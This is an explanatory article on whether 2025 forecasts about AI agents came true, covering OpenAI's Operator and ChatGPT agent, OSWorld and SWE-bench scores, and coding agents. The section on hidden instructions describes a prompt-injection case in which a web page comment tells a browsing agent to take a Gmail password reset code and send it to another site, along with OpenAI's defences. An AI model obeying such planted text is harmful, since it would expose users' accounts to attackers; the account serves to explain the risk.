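# The forecasts that 2025 would be the year of AI agents, and what was delivered

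## What was forecast for 2025, and how the forecasts can be scored

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works towards a goal by choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. In late 2024 and early 2025, the heads of AI companies, software vendors, investors and analysts forecast that agents would start working as digital coworkers during 2025. In March 2025, Sarah Friar, finance chief of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, told a Goldman Sachs conference that "2025 is the year of agents", according to TelecomTalk, and added that the whole industry now used the term.

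By the end of 2025, agents that write software and agents that compile research reports had found paying customers. Agents meant to operate ordinary software or run parts of a business unattended fell well short of the forecasts. Whether each forecaster was wrong, early or partly right depends on what they predicted and what they meant by "agent", a word that people in the industry used in at least two quite different ways.

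### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or press a button. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a second program, the harness, which does those things when the model outputs instructions for them.

Suppose a shop's website has started charging sales tax twice, and a programmer gives the problem to an agent. The harness sends the model a description of the fault and a list of tools for searching the code, opening files, changing files and running the tests. The model replies with a request to search the code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search, adds the matching lines to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model then sends requests, in turn, to open one file, change two lines and run the tests. One test fails, so the harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the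 model replies with a second change. The tests then pass, and the loop ends when the model replies with a short note to the programmer instead of another request.

The modest definition of an agent requires only that cycle of goal, action, result and next action. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, wrote: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). The goal determines when the loop stops. The growing conversation serves as short-term memory, and longer-term memory requires extra tools. The goal can come from a person or from another model that hands over a piece of work. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used nearly the same definition at a developer conference in May 2025. Willison complained that every earlier talk there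 had used the word "agent" dozens of times without usefully defining it.

The software engineer Solomon Hykes offered a ruder version that June, which Willison also recorded, calling an agent a model "wrecking its environment in a loop". Hykes was joking, but every turn of the loop is another chance to go wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made this objection in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, a mid-2025 check on the year's promises. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step the figure is 82%. This calculation assumes that mistakes go unnoticed, but in the tax example the failing test exposed one in time for a repair.

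### Two meanings of "agent"

Willison had once asked for definitions of "agent" on Twitter, received 211, and used an AI model to sort them into 13 groups. The one he liked least treats agents as replacements for human staff. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a milder form of it in an October 2025 interview, saying an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". This standard is far more demanding, because an employee remembers last month's instructions, learns the job, and can use whatever software the office runs. Karpathy said that current agents could do none of this and that the fixes would take about a decade.

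One day before hearing that interview, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. His note on the conversation, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), attributed much of the disagreement to different meanings of "agent". In his view, human replacements that learn on the job were certainly not arriving in 2025, but coding agents that run tools in a loop already existed. The two also disagreed on substance, since Karpathy had found coding agents unhelpful on a recent project. Still, specifying which kind of agent is meant would resolve a good part of the dispute over whether 2025 was the year of agents.

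Willison thought OpenAI was the biggest single source of confusion about the term "agent". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, often described agents as systems that do work for people independently. In March 2025 the company released a programming kit for agents that fitted the tools-in-a-loop definition, and in July it gave the name "ChatGPT agent" to a feature that operates a web browser. Willison also said that programs cannot be held accountable, however well they use tools. A manager cannot, for example, usefully put one on a performance improvement plan.

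It is fair to hold forecasters to the demanding standard if they used the language of employment, speaking of coworkers, a workforce or a human resources department. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, was still using that language in October 2025. In *Jensen Huang says the future workforce will be a mix*, Ma (2025) reported that he pictured companies licensing or hiring "digital humans" and then having to onboard them.

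### What the forecasters said, and what they had to sell

Altman made the forecast that later verdicts on the year repeatedly referred to. In *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, Altman wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Altman hedged this forecast with "we believe", "may", "first" and the quotation marks around joining the workforce. In the preceding sentence, which has fewer hedges, Altman said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Within weeks, rumours that OpenAI already had AGI led Altman to tell followers to cut their expectations "100x", as Nolan (2025) reported on 20 January in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. This correction concerned AGI,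 and Altman did not withdraw the forecast about agents.

A second post by Altman, *Three Observations*, dated 9 February 2025, is more careful and more informative. Altman wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. The agent would have no great new ideas, would need a lot of human supervision, and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He then asked readers to imagine a thousand or a million such junior colleagues, and agents like them in every field of office work. He gave no dates for any of this. His only statement about 2025 itself was that people would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024.

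Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was less guarded. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Weil said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios's *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*. Weil gave the examples of filling in forms and making restaurant reservations, and said there was "no question" that it would succeed at these. Qualcomm, a chipmaker, sponsored the session and used part of it to promote AI that runs on customers' own machines. Weil repeated the forecast in Las Vegas on 11 March and added that people would soon count how many agents they had solving problems for them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*.

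Friar had made her version of the forecast a few days earlier, and she named specific products. She told the Goldman Sachs audience that this was "not vapor ware" because OpenAI already had three agents working: Deep Research, which writes reports; Operator, which carries out errands on the web; and a software engineer. She then said that the software engineer "is coming". She also spoke at length about the enormous capital that data centers would need. The forecast suited OpenAI because it was selling subscriptions to customers and a growth story to investors.

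Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was also at Davos that week and spoke of "virtual collaborators". At a dinner there, TIME reported, he predicted that they would operate "a lot like a co-worker". He gave more detail in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. The assistant would write code, test it and deploy it to a trial environment, draft design documents, send emails and Slack messages, talk to colleagues, and check in with its user "every once in a while". Amodei suspected, but was "not promising", that "a very strong version" would arrive in 2025, perhaps in the first half. He also told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Marcus, that 2025 would be the year AI could do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional" does. Anthropic planned to release a new model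 within six months and sold its models largely to businesses, the natural buyers of a virtual collaborator.

Huang had spoken two weeks earlier, on 6 January, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas. He announced that "the age of AI Agentics is here", according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'* (Seipel, 2025). He called agents "the new digital workforce" and said every company's IT department would become the HR department for agents "in the future". BeInCrypto quotes the trillion-dollar line more fully, including a "probably" and a "likely" that the headline omits. The keynote also launched a new family of graphics chips, and Nvidia's own summary lists models and ready-made "blueprints" for building customer support, fraud detection and supply chain agents. Nvidia had a more direct interest in agents than any other forecaster here because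 it sells the computing they use. An agent calls its model again at every turn of the loop, so its work takes far more computing than a single chatbot answer.

Investors were, if anything, more cautious. Sapphire Ventures, which backs business software companies, published *Top 10 AI Trends & Predictions for 2025* in December 2024. It called the effect of agents up to then "negligible" and expected "material impact" in 2025 in customer support, IT, sales and security. It also expected high-profile failures and a wave of "agent-washing", in which vendors relabel older features as agents, and thought fully agentic workflows were probably years off. It predicted that at least one of the very largest technology companies would claim $1 billion in cost savings from agents during the year. Foundation Capital's *Ten predictions for tech and AI in 2025* was bolder and vaguer, forecasting that AI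 companies would succeed by selling "actual work completion". The firm invests in start-ups that hope to do this. Sequoia Capital, also a venture investor, expected only that it would become clear in 2025 which of the previous year's ideas "really work".

Academics at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), who had no agents to sell, also named agents as a major trend for 2025, so salesmanship does not fully explain the forecasts. They described teams of specialised agents working together under high-level human guidance, a more modest prediction than a digital workforce but in the same direction. A forecaster's commercial interest is still a reason to read a forecast closely, and especially to notice which claims could never be proved wrong.

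Sceptics also had a stake in the outcome. Marcus published 25 predictions on 1 January 2025. Marcus wrote with high confidence, in *Review of past predictions*, that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. Marcus also predicted, with medium confidence, that companies would keep experimenting but large-scale use would stay tentative. Marcus writes a newsletter with 50,000 subscribers and has argued for years that language models need combining with older, rule-based methods, so a bad year for agents would support that argument. At the end of 2025 Marcus counted sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one on agents. The tally deserves some discount because Marcus did the grading and the list included safe bets such as continuing copyright lawsuits and no AGI within the year.

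Other, narrower forecasts from the same months were that AI would soon write most code, that customers of Salesforce and Microsoft would take on "digital labor", and that a specific share of businesses would adopt agents by a specific date. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario that begins with clumsy agents and progresses to superhuman ones.

### Forecasts and slogans

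A forecast is checkable if two people who disagree about AI could still agree afterwards on whether it came true. This requires a specific event, a date and, if the event is a matter of degree, a threshold. Few of the statements above meet these requirements.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | By when | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil, Davos | ChatGPT fills in forms and books restaurants | End of 2025 | How often it must succeed |
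| Amodei, Davos | An assistant codes, writes documents and messages colleagues with occasional check-ins | End of 2025, perhaps June | What counts as "very strong" |
| Altman, *Reflections* | Agents materially change some companies' output | End of 2025 | A probability, and a size for "materially" |
| Altman, *Three Observations* | An agent does most of a junior engineer's tasks of up to two days or so | "Eventually" | A date |
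| Huang, CES | Agents form a digital workforce | Now, or "in the future" | Any test at all |
| Sapphire Ventures | A giant technology company claims $1 billion in savings from agents | End of 2025 | Nothing |
| Marcus | Agents stay unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | A standard of reliability, and of narrowness |

Huang's announcement is a slogan that no event in 2025 could have shown to be false, as are most sentences of the form "this is the year of". Sapphire's prediction is easy to check, but a press release would make it true even if no one saved any money. Marcus's exception for "very narrow use cases" is also vague, because programming could be counted as a narrow use or as one of the largest categories of skilled office work. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, and probably less than 5%, but that bound is so loose that most enthusiasts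 could have agreed with it.

A subtler problem is that Altman's "may" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance, and the two would score very differently. Forecasting researchers often grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the event did not happen, a 30% forecast would score a respectable 0.09, while an 80% forecast would score 0.64, which is very poor.

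### Four questions for scoring a forecast

Since most of the forecasts bundle several claims together, it helps to take them apart. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Could agents do the task?
2. Was a product available?
3. Did people keep using it?
4. Did it change what companies produced?

The forecasts can be scored on four questions, each of which needs different evidence. Controlled tests show whether an agent can do a task, and how often. Release dates, prices and sign-up rules show whether it was available, and to whom. Continued use is better measured by how many people came back or renewed than by how many tried the product. A change in output is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing similar teams or firms with and without agents, which vendors' case studies almost never do. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, since companies buy products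 that turn out not to work, and capable systems can sit unused because the interface is poor or a manager hasn't approved them.

Altman's sentence in *Reflections* is a good test case. It names no task, so ability has to be judged against the phrase "join the workforce". By December 2025, agents could do this in programming, with qualifications, but not in most other office work. Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, found no equivalent of the coding agents in other fields, and described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The test of availability was clearly met, since OpenAI and its competitors had agents on sale from early in the year. Continued use was uneven, with coding and research agents keeping customers far better than ChatGPT agent. Even a usually enthusiastic commentator quoted by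 Marcus could not find a use for ChatGPT agent.

The remaining part of Altman's sentence, on the output of companies, is the one with economic content. In November 2025 Friar gave the example of the drug maker Amgen, which she said was using OpenAI's products to speed its regulatory filings by weeks or even months. If so, that is a material change at one company. But this is a seller's account of a customer, and it does not separate the work of agents from that of ordinary chatbots. Altman's forecast was roughly right if a few software teams count as "companies" and "first" is taken literally, but it was wrong for 2025 on the more natural reading of "workforce".

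Altman was already assessing the year on 10 June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that it had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and that writing code would never be the same. This is a smaller claim than the one he made in January, because it covers the arrival of agents and their abilities but not the output of companies.

A forecast like Altman's includes both an event and a date, and it can be right about the event but wrong about the date. If agents change what companies produce in the autumn of 2026, the forecast for 2025 will still be wrong, but only by about a year, much less than the error of someone who expected the change in the late 2030s. Some delay is likely because a model that can do a task in March still needs a product built around it. Customers then run a pilot, a limited trial inside the organization, and argue over what the agent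 may access and who checks its work. Any effect on output appears in the accounts even later. A check in December 2025 could easily come halfway through that process. A second check in December 2026 would separate the forecasts that were early from those that were wrong about the event. But for a company that cut staff in January 2025 because it expected digital replacements, a forecast that came true a year late was no more useful than one that never came true.

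## OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent: software that uses a computer for you

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, two days after Weil told an audience in Davos that ChatGPT would soon fill in forms and book restaurants. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as an agent with its own web browser that could order groceries, fill in forms and book a campsite. OpenAI was working on it with companies including DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable and Uber. At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it.

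### How a computer-use agent works

The coding agent in the sales tax example works through text. It requests a search and gets lines of code back. Many websites have no text interface for outside programs, so a computer-use agent operates the page a person would see, using a virtual mouse and keyboard.

Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday at seven. The harness opens a restaurant's website, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the request. The model writes out its reasoning about what is on the screen, then chooses one action, such as a click at a particular point. The harness performs the click and sends a new screenshot. If it shows an open calendar, the model clicks on Friday, after closing any advertisement that covers the calendar. The cycle repeats until the booking is ready or the model needs help. When the site asks for a password, a card number or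 a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), Operator hands the browser to the user and takes no screenshots of what the user types. It asks the user to confirm before it makes the reservation.

The model behind Operator combined the image recognition of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards actions that lead to success. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) stressed that this approach was general, since one model could in principle use any program built for people. But a task that needs twenty clicks takes roughly twenty rounds of taking a screenshot, reasoning and acting, and misreading one screenshot can spoil the result.

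### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI was fairly open about Operator's weak points. It published results from ten attempts at each of several tasks, which it had picked to show both strengths and weaknesses.

| Task | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a seven-item shopping list to a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
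| Find a London concert hall, with detailed hints about the website | 8 |
| Find the same hall without the hints | 3 |
| Format a short text in an online editor | 4 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse by price, size and energy efficiency | 3 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a score of 8 from a 9, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is clear. Operator could repeat simple actions reliably but struggled with unfamiliar layouts and searches with many conditions. The hints in the concert hall task included the booking hours and pointed to the page's filters, and someone who knows a website well enough to give such hints has less need of an agent.

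The launch demonstration was unambitious. Altman and three colleagues typed requests for a dinner reservation, tickets and groceries, then watched the agent work in a browser. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent types, clicks, orders things* (2025) observed that these errands were already easy without AI. It called the time saved "pretty minimal", because the user still had to supply passwords and make sure the agent did not make unwanted purchases with a credit card.

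On 17 July OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and made it available on cheaper subscriptions. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that many requests people had made of Operator were better suited to Deep Research, its report-writing agent. The new product combined the two. Besides the visual browser, it had a text-only browser, a terminal for typed commands and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI suggested using it to plan and buy a Japanese breakfast for four, book travel or turn an analysis of competitors into slides, though it warned that the slides could look rudimentary. In the company's own test on professional tasks, expert judges rated the agent's work as equal to or better than a human's in about half the cases.

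Newport's story of ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu dates from this period. It is only one anecdote, but the agent was on a property website, and Operator had failed at property searches seven times in ten. OpenAI had said in January that Operator would hand control back to the user when it got stuck. An agent that keeps trying for a quarter of an hour is worse than one that gives up at once, because the user finds out later that the job still needs doing.

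The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of the effort, who said that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly users around its launch, or about 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant all 680 million weekly users, the agent peaked at 0.6%. If it meant only subscribers, the agent passed the goal at launch and then fell below 3%, assuming the number of subscribers did not shrink. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

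The Information's source thought usage declined because people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent. Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, blamed reliability. He had predicted that web agents would become the next major killer application in consumer AI during 2025. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked that prediction "Wrong" because the products made good demonstrations but did not work consistently enough for everyday use. The two explanations are compatible, since people who cannot tell in advance which errands an agent will complete have trouble finding any worth handing over. Slow distribution cannot explain the decline, because millions of people had the product and tried it. OpenAI's usage limits cannot explain it either. They were tight, but most subscribers got 40 requests a month, which is plenty for someone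 who wants to use an agent once a week.

### A test score that tripled

While users were leaving, scores on OSWorld, the main test of computer use, were climbing fast. It has 361 tasks, mostly simple ones such as adding page numbers to a document or duplicating slides, on a Linux computer. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the machine, for example whether the document now has page numbers. According to Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of agents, the benchmark's creators measured a success rate of 72.36% for humans and 12.24% for the best early model.

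According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score rose from 24.5% at the start of 2025 to 72.6% at the end. The model behind Operator had already reached 38.1% in January. Taken at face value, these scores mean that agents matched people's performance within a year.

That reading is too generous, because the test changed. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI noted that an update in July altered most of the tasks and that about a tenth depend on live data from the web. The human figure comes from the original version. Epoch AI also noted that an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, so part of the gain may reflect skill at writing commands. Agents certainly improved a great deal, but "tripled" is not a precise measure of how much.

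The test also gave the model more independence than the product did. An OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published gives the model full authority to act, and tells it that nobody will be watching and not to ask for confirmation. Operator's customers, by contrast, had to take over for logins and payments, approve orders and emails before the agent sent them, and keep watching on sensitive sites such as their email. OpenAI had good reasons for these requirements, but they meant that a higher score for unattended work did not let customers leave Operator to finish such tasks alone.

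By a rough calculation, an agent could save only a little time on a short errand. Suppose the errand takes five minutes by hand, while an agent needs two minutes of the user's attention for the request, the login and the confirmation. If the agent fails, the user must also do the errand by hand. At Operator's 38.1% success rate on OSWorld, the user spends an average of 2 + 0.619 × 5, or about 5.1 minutes, slightly more than without an agent. At a 72.6% success rate, the average falls to about 3.4 minutes. The improvement during 2025 would therefore be enough to make the agent worth using, but with two more minutes of supervision per errand, it would again be slower than working by hand. The calculation also assumes that every failure is obvious and harmless, and some are not, such as booking a hotel for the wrong week.

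The agent's slowness made supervising it more of a burden, because the user had to stay at the screen instead of doing something else. OpenAI found that its model scored higher on OSWorld when it could take more steps, so some of the accuracy depended on taking longer.

### Hidden instructions and closed doors

The agent would have needed supervision even if every click had been correct. A web page can contain text written by an attacker, and a language model may follow that text as though it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, gives an example in which a user asks for a restaurant that suits a group's calendars and recent emails. One of the pages the agent visits has a malicious comment containing instructions to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail account and send it to another website. An attacker can attempt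 this without access to the user's computer by putting text on a page the agent is likely to read.

OpenAI trained its models to ignore such instructions and added a second model that could pause the agent when something on the screen looked suspicious. In an early internal test, Operator's model recognized all but one of the attacks, but attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. OpenAI told users that its safeguards did not remove every risk. It advised them against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," which is the kind of request a busy person would give a human assistant. The safest way to use the agent was to give it narrow tasks and access to few accounts, which also made it less useful.

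OpenAI barred Operator from many gambling sites and from drug and gun retailers, and trained it to refuse banking transactions. Companies with enterprise subscriptions had to switch ChatGPT agent on before their staff could use it. OpenAI's launch partners welcomed Operator, but Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers were still banning AI agents from their platforms in November 2026. Better models cannot fix this, because the bans apply however capable the agent is.

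Of these obstacles, unreliability and the need for supervision probably discouraged use the most in 2025. Prompt injection and blocked sites limited what satisfied users could go on to do, but most people who stopped using ChatGPT agent did so within months, and probably few of them had encountered a prompt injection attack.

### Computer use in 2026

By August 2026, agents could complete most tasks of the original OSWorld kind. Yutori, which sells web agents itself, reproduces the official results in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system of any design at 90.2%. The Fable 5 result is more informative because the model worked only through the screen, mouse and keyboard, with no separate channel for writing code. This removes much of the reason to suspect that agents were scoring well by avoiding the graphical interface.

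XLANG Lab has meanwhile built a harder test. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 automated checks, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Errors therefore compound, as Marcus warned. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, it would complete only a quarter of its tasks. Even the leading models have low rates of full completion. With credit for partly finished work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated in September. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the December figure would probably be higher.

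The reasons for failure have changed too. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the new test, reports that basic control of the screen is no longer the main problem. Instead, agents lose track of conditions the user set, miss information that arrives partway through a task, guess when they should ask, and skip checking their work. This is progress, although a guess can do more harm than a visible failure.

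OpenAI replaced its products quickly. On 9 July 2026, it began rolling out ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, 2026). It also started to retire Atlas, its separate web browser, and built a browser into the ChatGPT desktop app instead (PPC Land, *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*). ChatGPT agent is no longer available. This turnover may suggest that few customers used the products regularly, since companies do not usually withdraw products that customers rely on, but it could also be a sign of healthy experimentation.

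The closest successor to Weil's original idea is a personal agent called a dot, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. OpenAI told reporters that it can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own Linux computer in the cloud and also works through the services the user has connected to ChatGPT, so it has less clicking to do. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, reported using one more and more over the first few days and found its requests for permission well paced. Voorhees's main complaints, that a user could have only one dot and that it could connect to only one Mac at a time, suggest a wish for more of the product. But Voorhees writes for an Apple enthusiasts' site and runs scripts on several computers, so ordinary subscribers may not share this enthusiasm. Dots have since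 reached Britain and the European Union, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*.

Agents that click through software may suit businesses better than consumers, because businesses often depend on old programs that do not connect to one another. In November 2026 OpenAI started offering healthcare organizations agents that work across their existing software, under the heading *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

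Buying has taken longest. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Its replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, arrived on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent can pay without having the customer's card details. The customer reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele reported that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

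Weil's forecast was therefore right about the product but not about how well it would work. During 2025 ChatGPT did begin to fill in forms and book tables for paying customers, but too unreliably to justify "no question", and most of those who tried ChatGPT agent soon stopped. By December 2026 agents had become far better at short errands, and OpenAI had added a proper way to pay. It is less clear whether people use them habitually. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million subscribers include everyone who only chats, so those totals don't show whether dots have kept their users any better than ChatGPT agent did. The promise of an assistant that can spend people's money unsupervised is still unmet, since a customer whose dot orders the same groceries every week through ChatGPT Wallet has to approve each payment.

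## Coding agents and the forecast of automated programmers

Web agents in 2025 mostly offered to do errands that take people a few minutes. Programming is longer, better-paid work, and early that year two chief executives forecast when AI would automate it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta forecast an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer during 2025, and Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Both forecasts were more accurate than most made about agents that year, though how accurate depends on their exact wording and on whose code is counted.

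### What Zuckerberg and Amodei said

Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and the other companies working on the problem would "probably in 2025" have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. He said the AI would be "really expensive to run" at first, and that over time AI engineers would build a lot of the code in Meta's apps in place of human ones (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*).

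Zuckerberg gave investors a more cautious forecast on 29 January. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities "of around a good mid-level engineer". He did not know that it would be an external product any time soon, and he did not think anyone would see an AI engineer that year that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development". He expected 2025 to lay the groundwork for "a much more dramatic change" in 2026 and after. Investors therefore had reason to expect something closer to a working prototype in 2025 than the automated colleagues Rogan's listeners could easily have expected.

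In April, Zuckerberg said in an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. He meant agents that take a goal, run tests, find problems and write "higher quality code than the average very good person on the team", rather than autocomplete, which finishes a line as the programmer types. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* remarked that the goalposts had moved. This is a little unfair, since the April forecast was about how much code such an agent would write. The January forecast was about whether one would exist, and its deadline was still eight months away.

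In March 2025, Amodei was asked about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

Amodei qualified the forecast in his next sentence, which most retellings leave out. He said the programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code that other people had written, and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over these jobs too, but gave no date. He also gave no probability for the forecast about code, though the same evening he put 70 or 80 percent confidence on a much bigger claim,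 that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. By his timeline, AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and might be writing "essentially all" of it by March 2026.

### From a bug report to a finished change

In the sales tax example, a programmer waited at the keyboard. Coding agents can also start from a bug report and return a finished change. Zuckerberg's predicted AI engineer would have to work this way.

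Suppose a user in Paris complains that a calendar program moves events starting at midnight to the previous day when it exports them. A programmer assigns the complaint to an agent. The harness sends the model the complaint, a list of tools and usually a guidance file, which the project's programmers keep alongside the code. The file gives plain-language instructions, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. The model uses the tools to search for the export code and open the matching files. It then writes a test that exports a midnight event and checks the date. The test fails, which confirms the bug.

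One line in the export code converts every time to London time, where midnight in Paris is still 11 p.m. the day before. The model deletes the line. The new test passes, but an older test, for a call between Paris and New York, now fails. Given the error message, the model writes a conversion that keeps each event's own time zone, and every test passes. The agent saves the change to the project's history as a commit, often with a note that lists the agent as co-author. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version of the program. Another programmer reads the proposal and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

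How much of this happens without a person depends on the settings. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a range from programmers who approve every action to "particularly trusting users" who let the harness accept whatever the model requests. Many programmers do other work while the agent runs and check on it when it stops. They can also interrupt it with advice, such as which part of the program to change.

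An agent's success seems to depend a good deal on the developer's guidance. Robbes and colleagues cite an observational study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers who split a task into smaller ones did better than those who handed it over whole. The main obstacle was unwritten knowledge about the project, and agents did better when developers supplied it. In the calendar example, the missing knowledge might be that one large customer's software rejects files with more than one time zone. No test covers that, so the agent's change would pass every test and still break the customer's calendar.

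### SWE-bench Verified and what it leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents in 2025, followed much the same cycle. It consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, a larger collection by academic researchers. Programmers had removed issues that were too vague to act on and those whose tests would reject a good solution.

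For each issue, the agent receives the report and a copy of the project from just before a human fixed the problem. It does not see the tests used to grade it. When it submits a change, a program runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass, so a change that fixes the bug but breaks something else gets no credit.

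Anthropic reported a score of 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The failure rate roughly halved in nine months, but the later score does not mean that the model could handle four-fifths of a programmer's job.

Most of the issues are small. The programmers who checked them estimated that an experienced engineer could fix about nine in ten within an hour. The projects are well-known Python libraries with good tests, while a company's own code may be in several languages and have few tests or none. Since the issues and the human fixes are public, some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. A change that passes the tests may also be unwelcome because it repeats code from elsewhere in the project or is so convoluted that the next programmer to work on it has to start again, and the score does not reflect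 these problems.

Someone else has also decided what needs doing in all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The benchmark mostly doesn't measure the work that Amodei said would remain for programmers (saying what the software should do, design, fitting in with other people's code, security). A high score is good evidence for a forecast about who writes the code, but much weaker evidence for one about engineers.

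### Claude Code, Codex and their users

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, a month before Amodei's talk. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. OpenAI followed in the spring with Codex, the automated software engineer that Friar had said "is coming". Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot also offered agents.

Anthropic said that by September Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million in annualized revenue, which means about $42 million a month multiplied by twelve. Most of the growth was recent, so the product had earned far less than $500 million by then. Anthropic was also announcing a new round of investment at the time. Even so, this was a lot of revenue for a tool that had been on general sale for less than four months, and ChatGPT agent was losing most of its users that same autumn.

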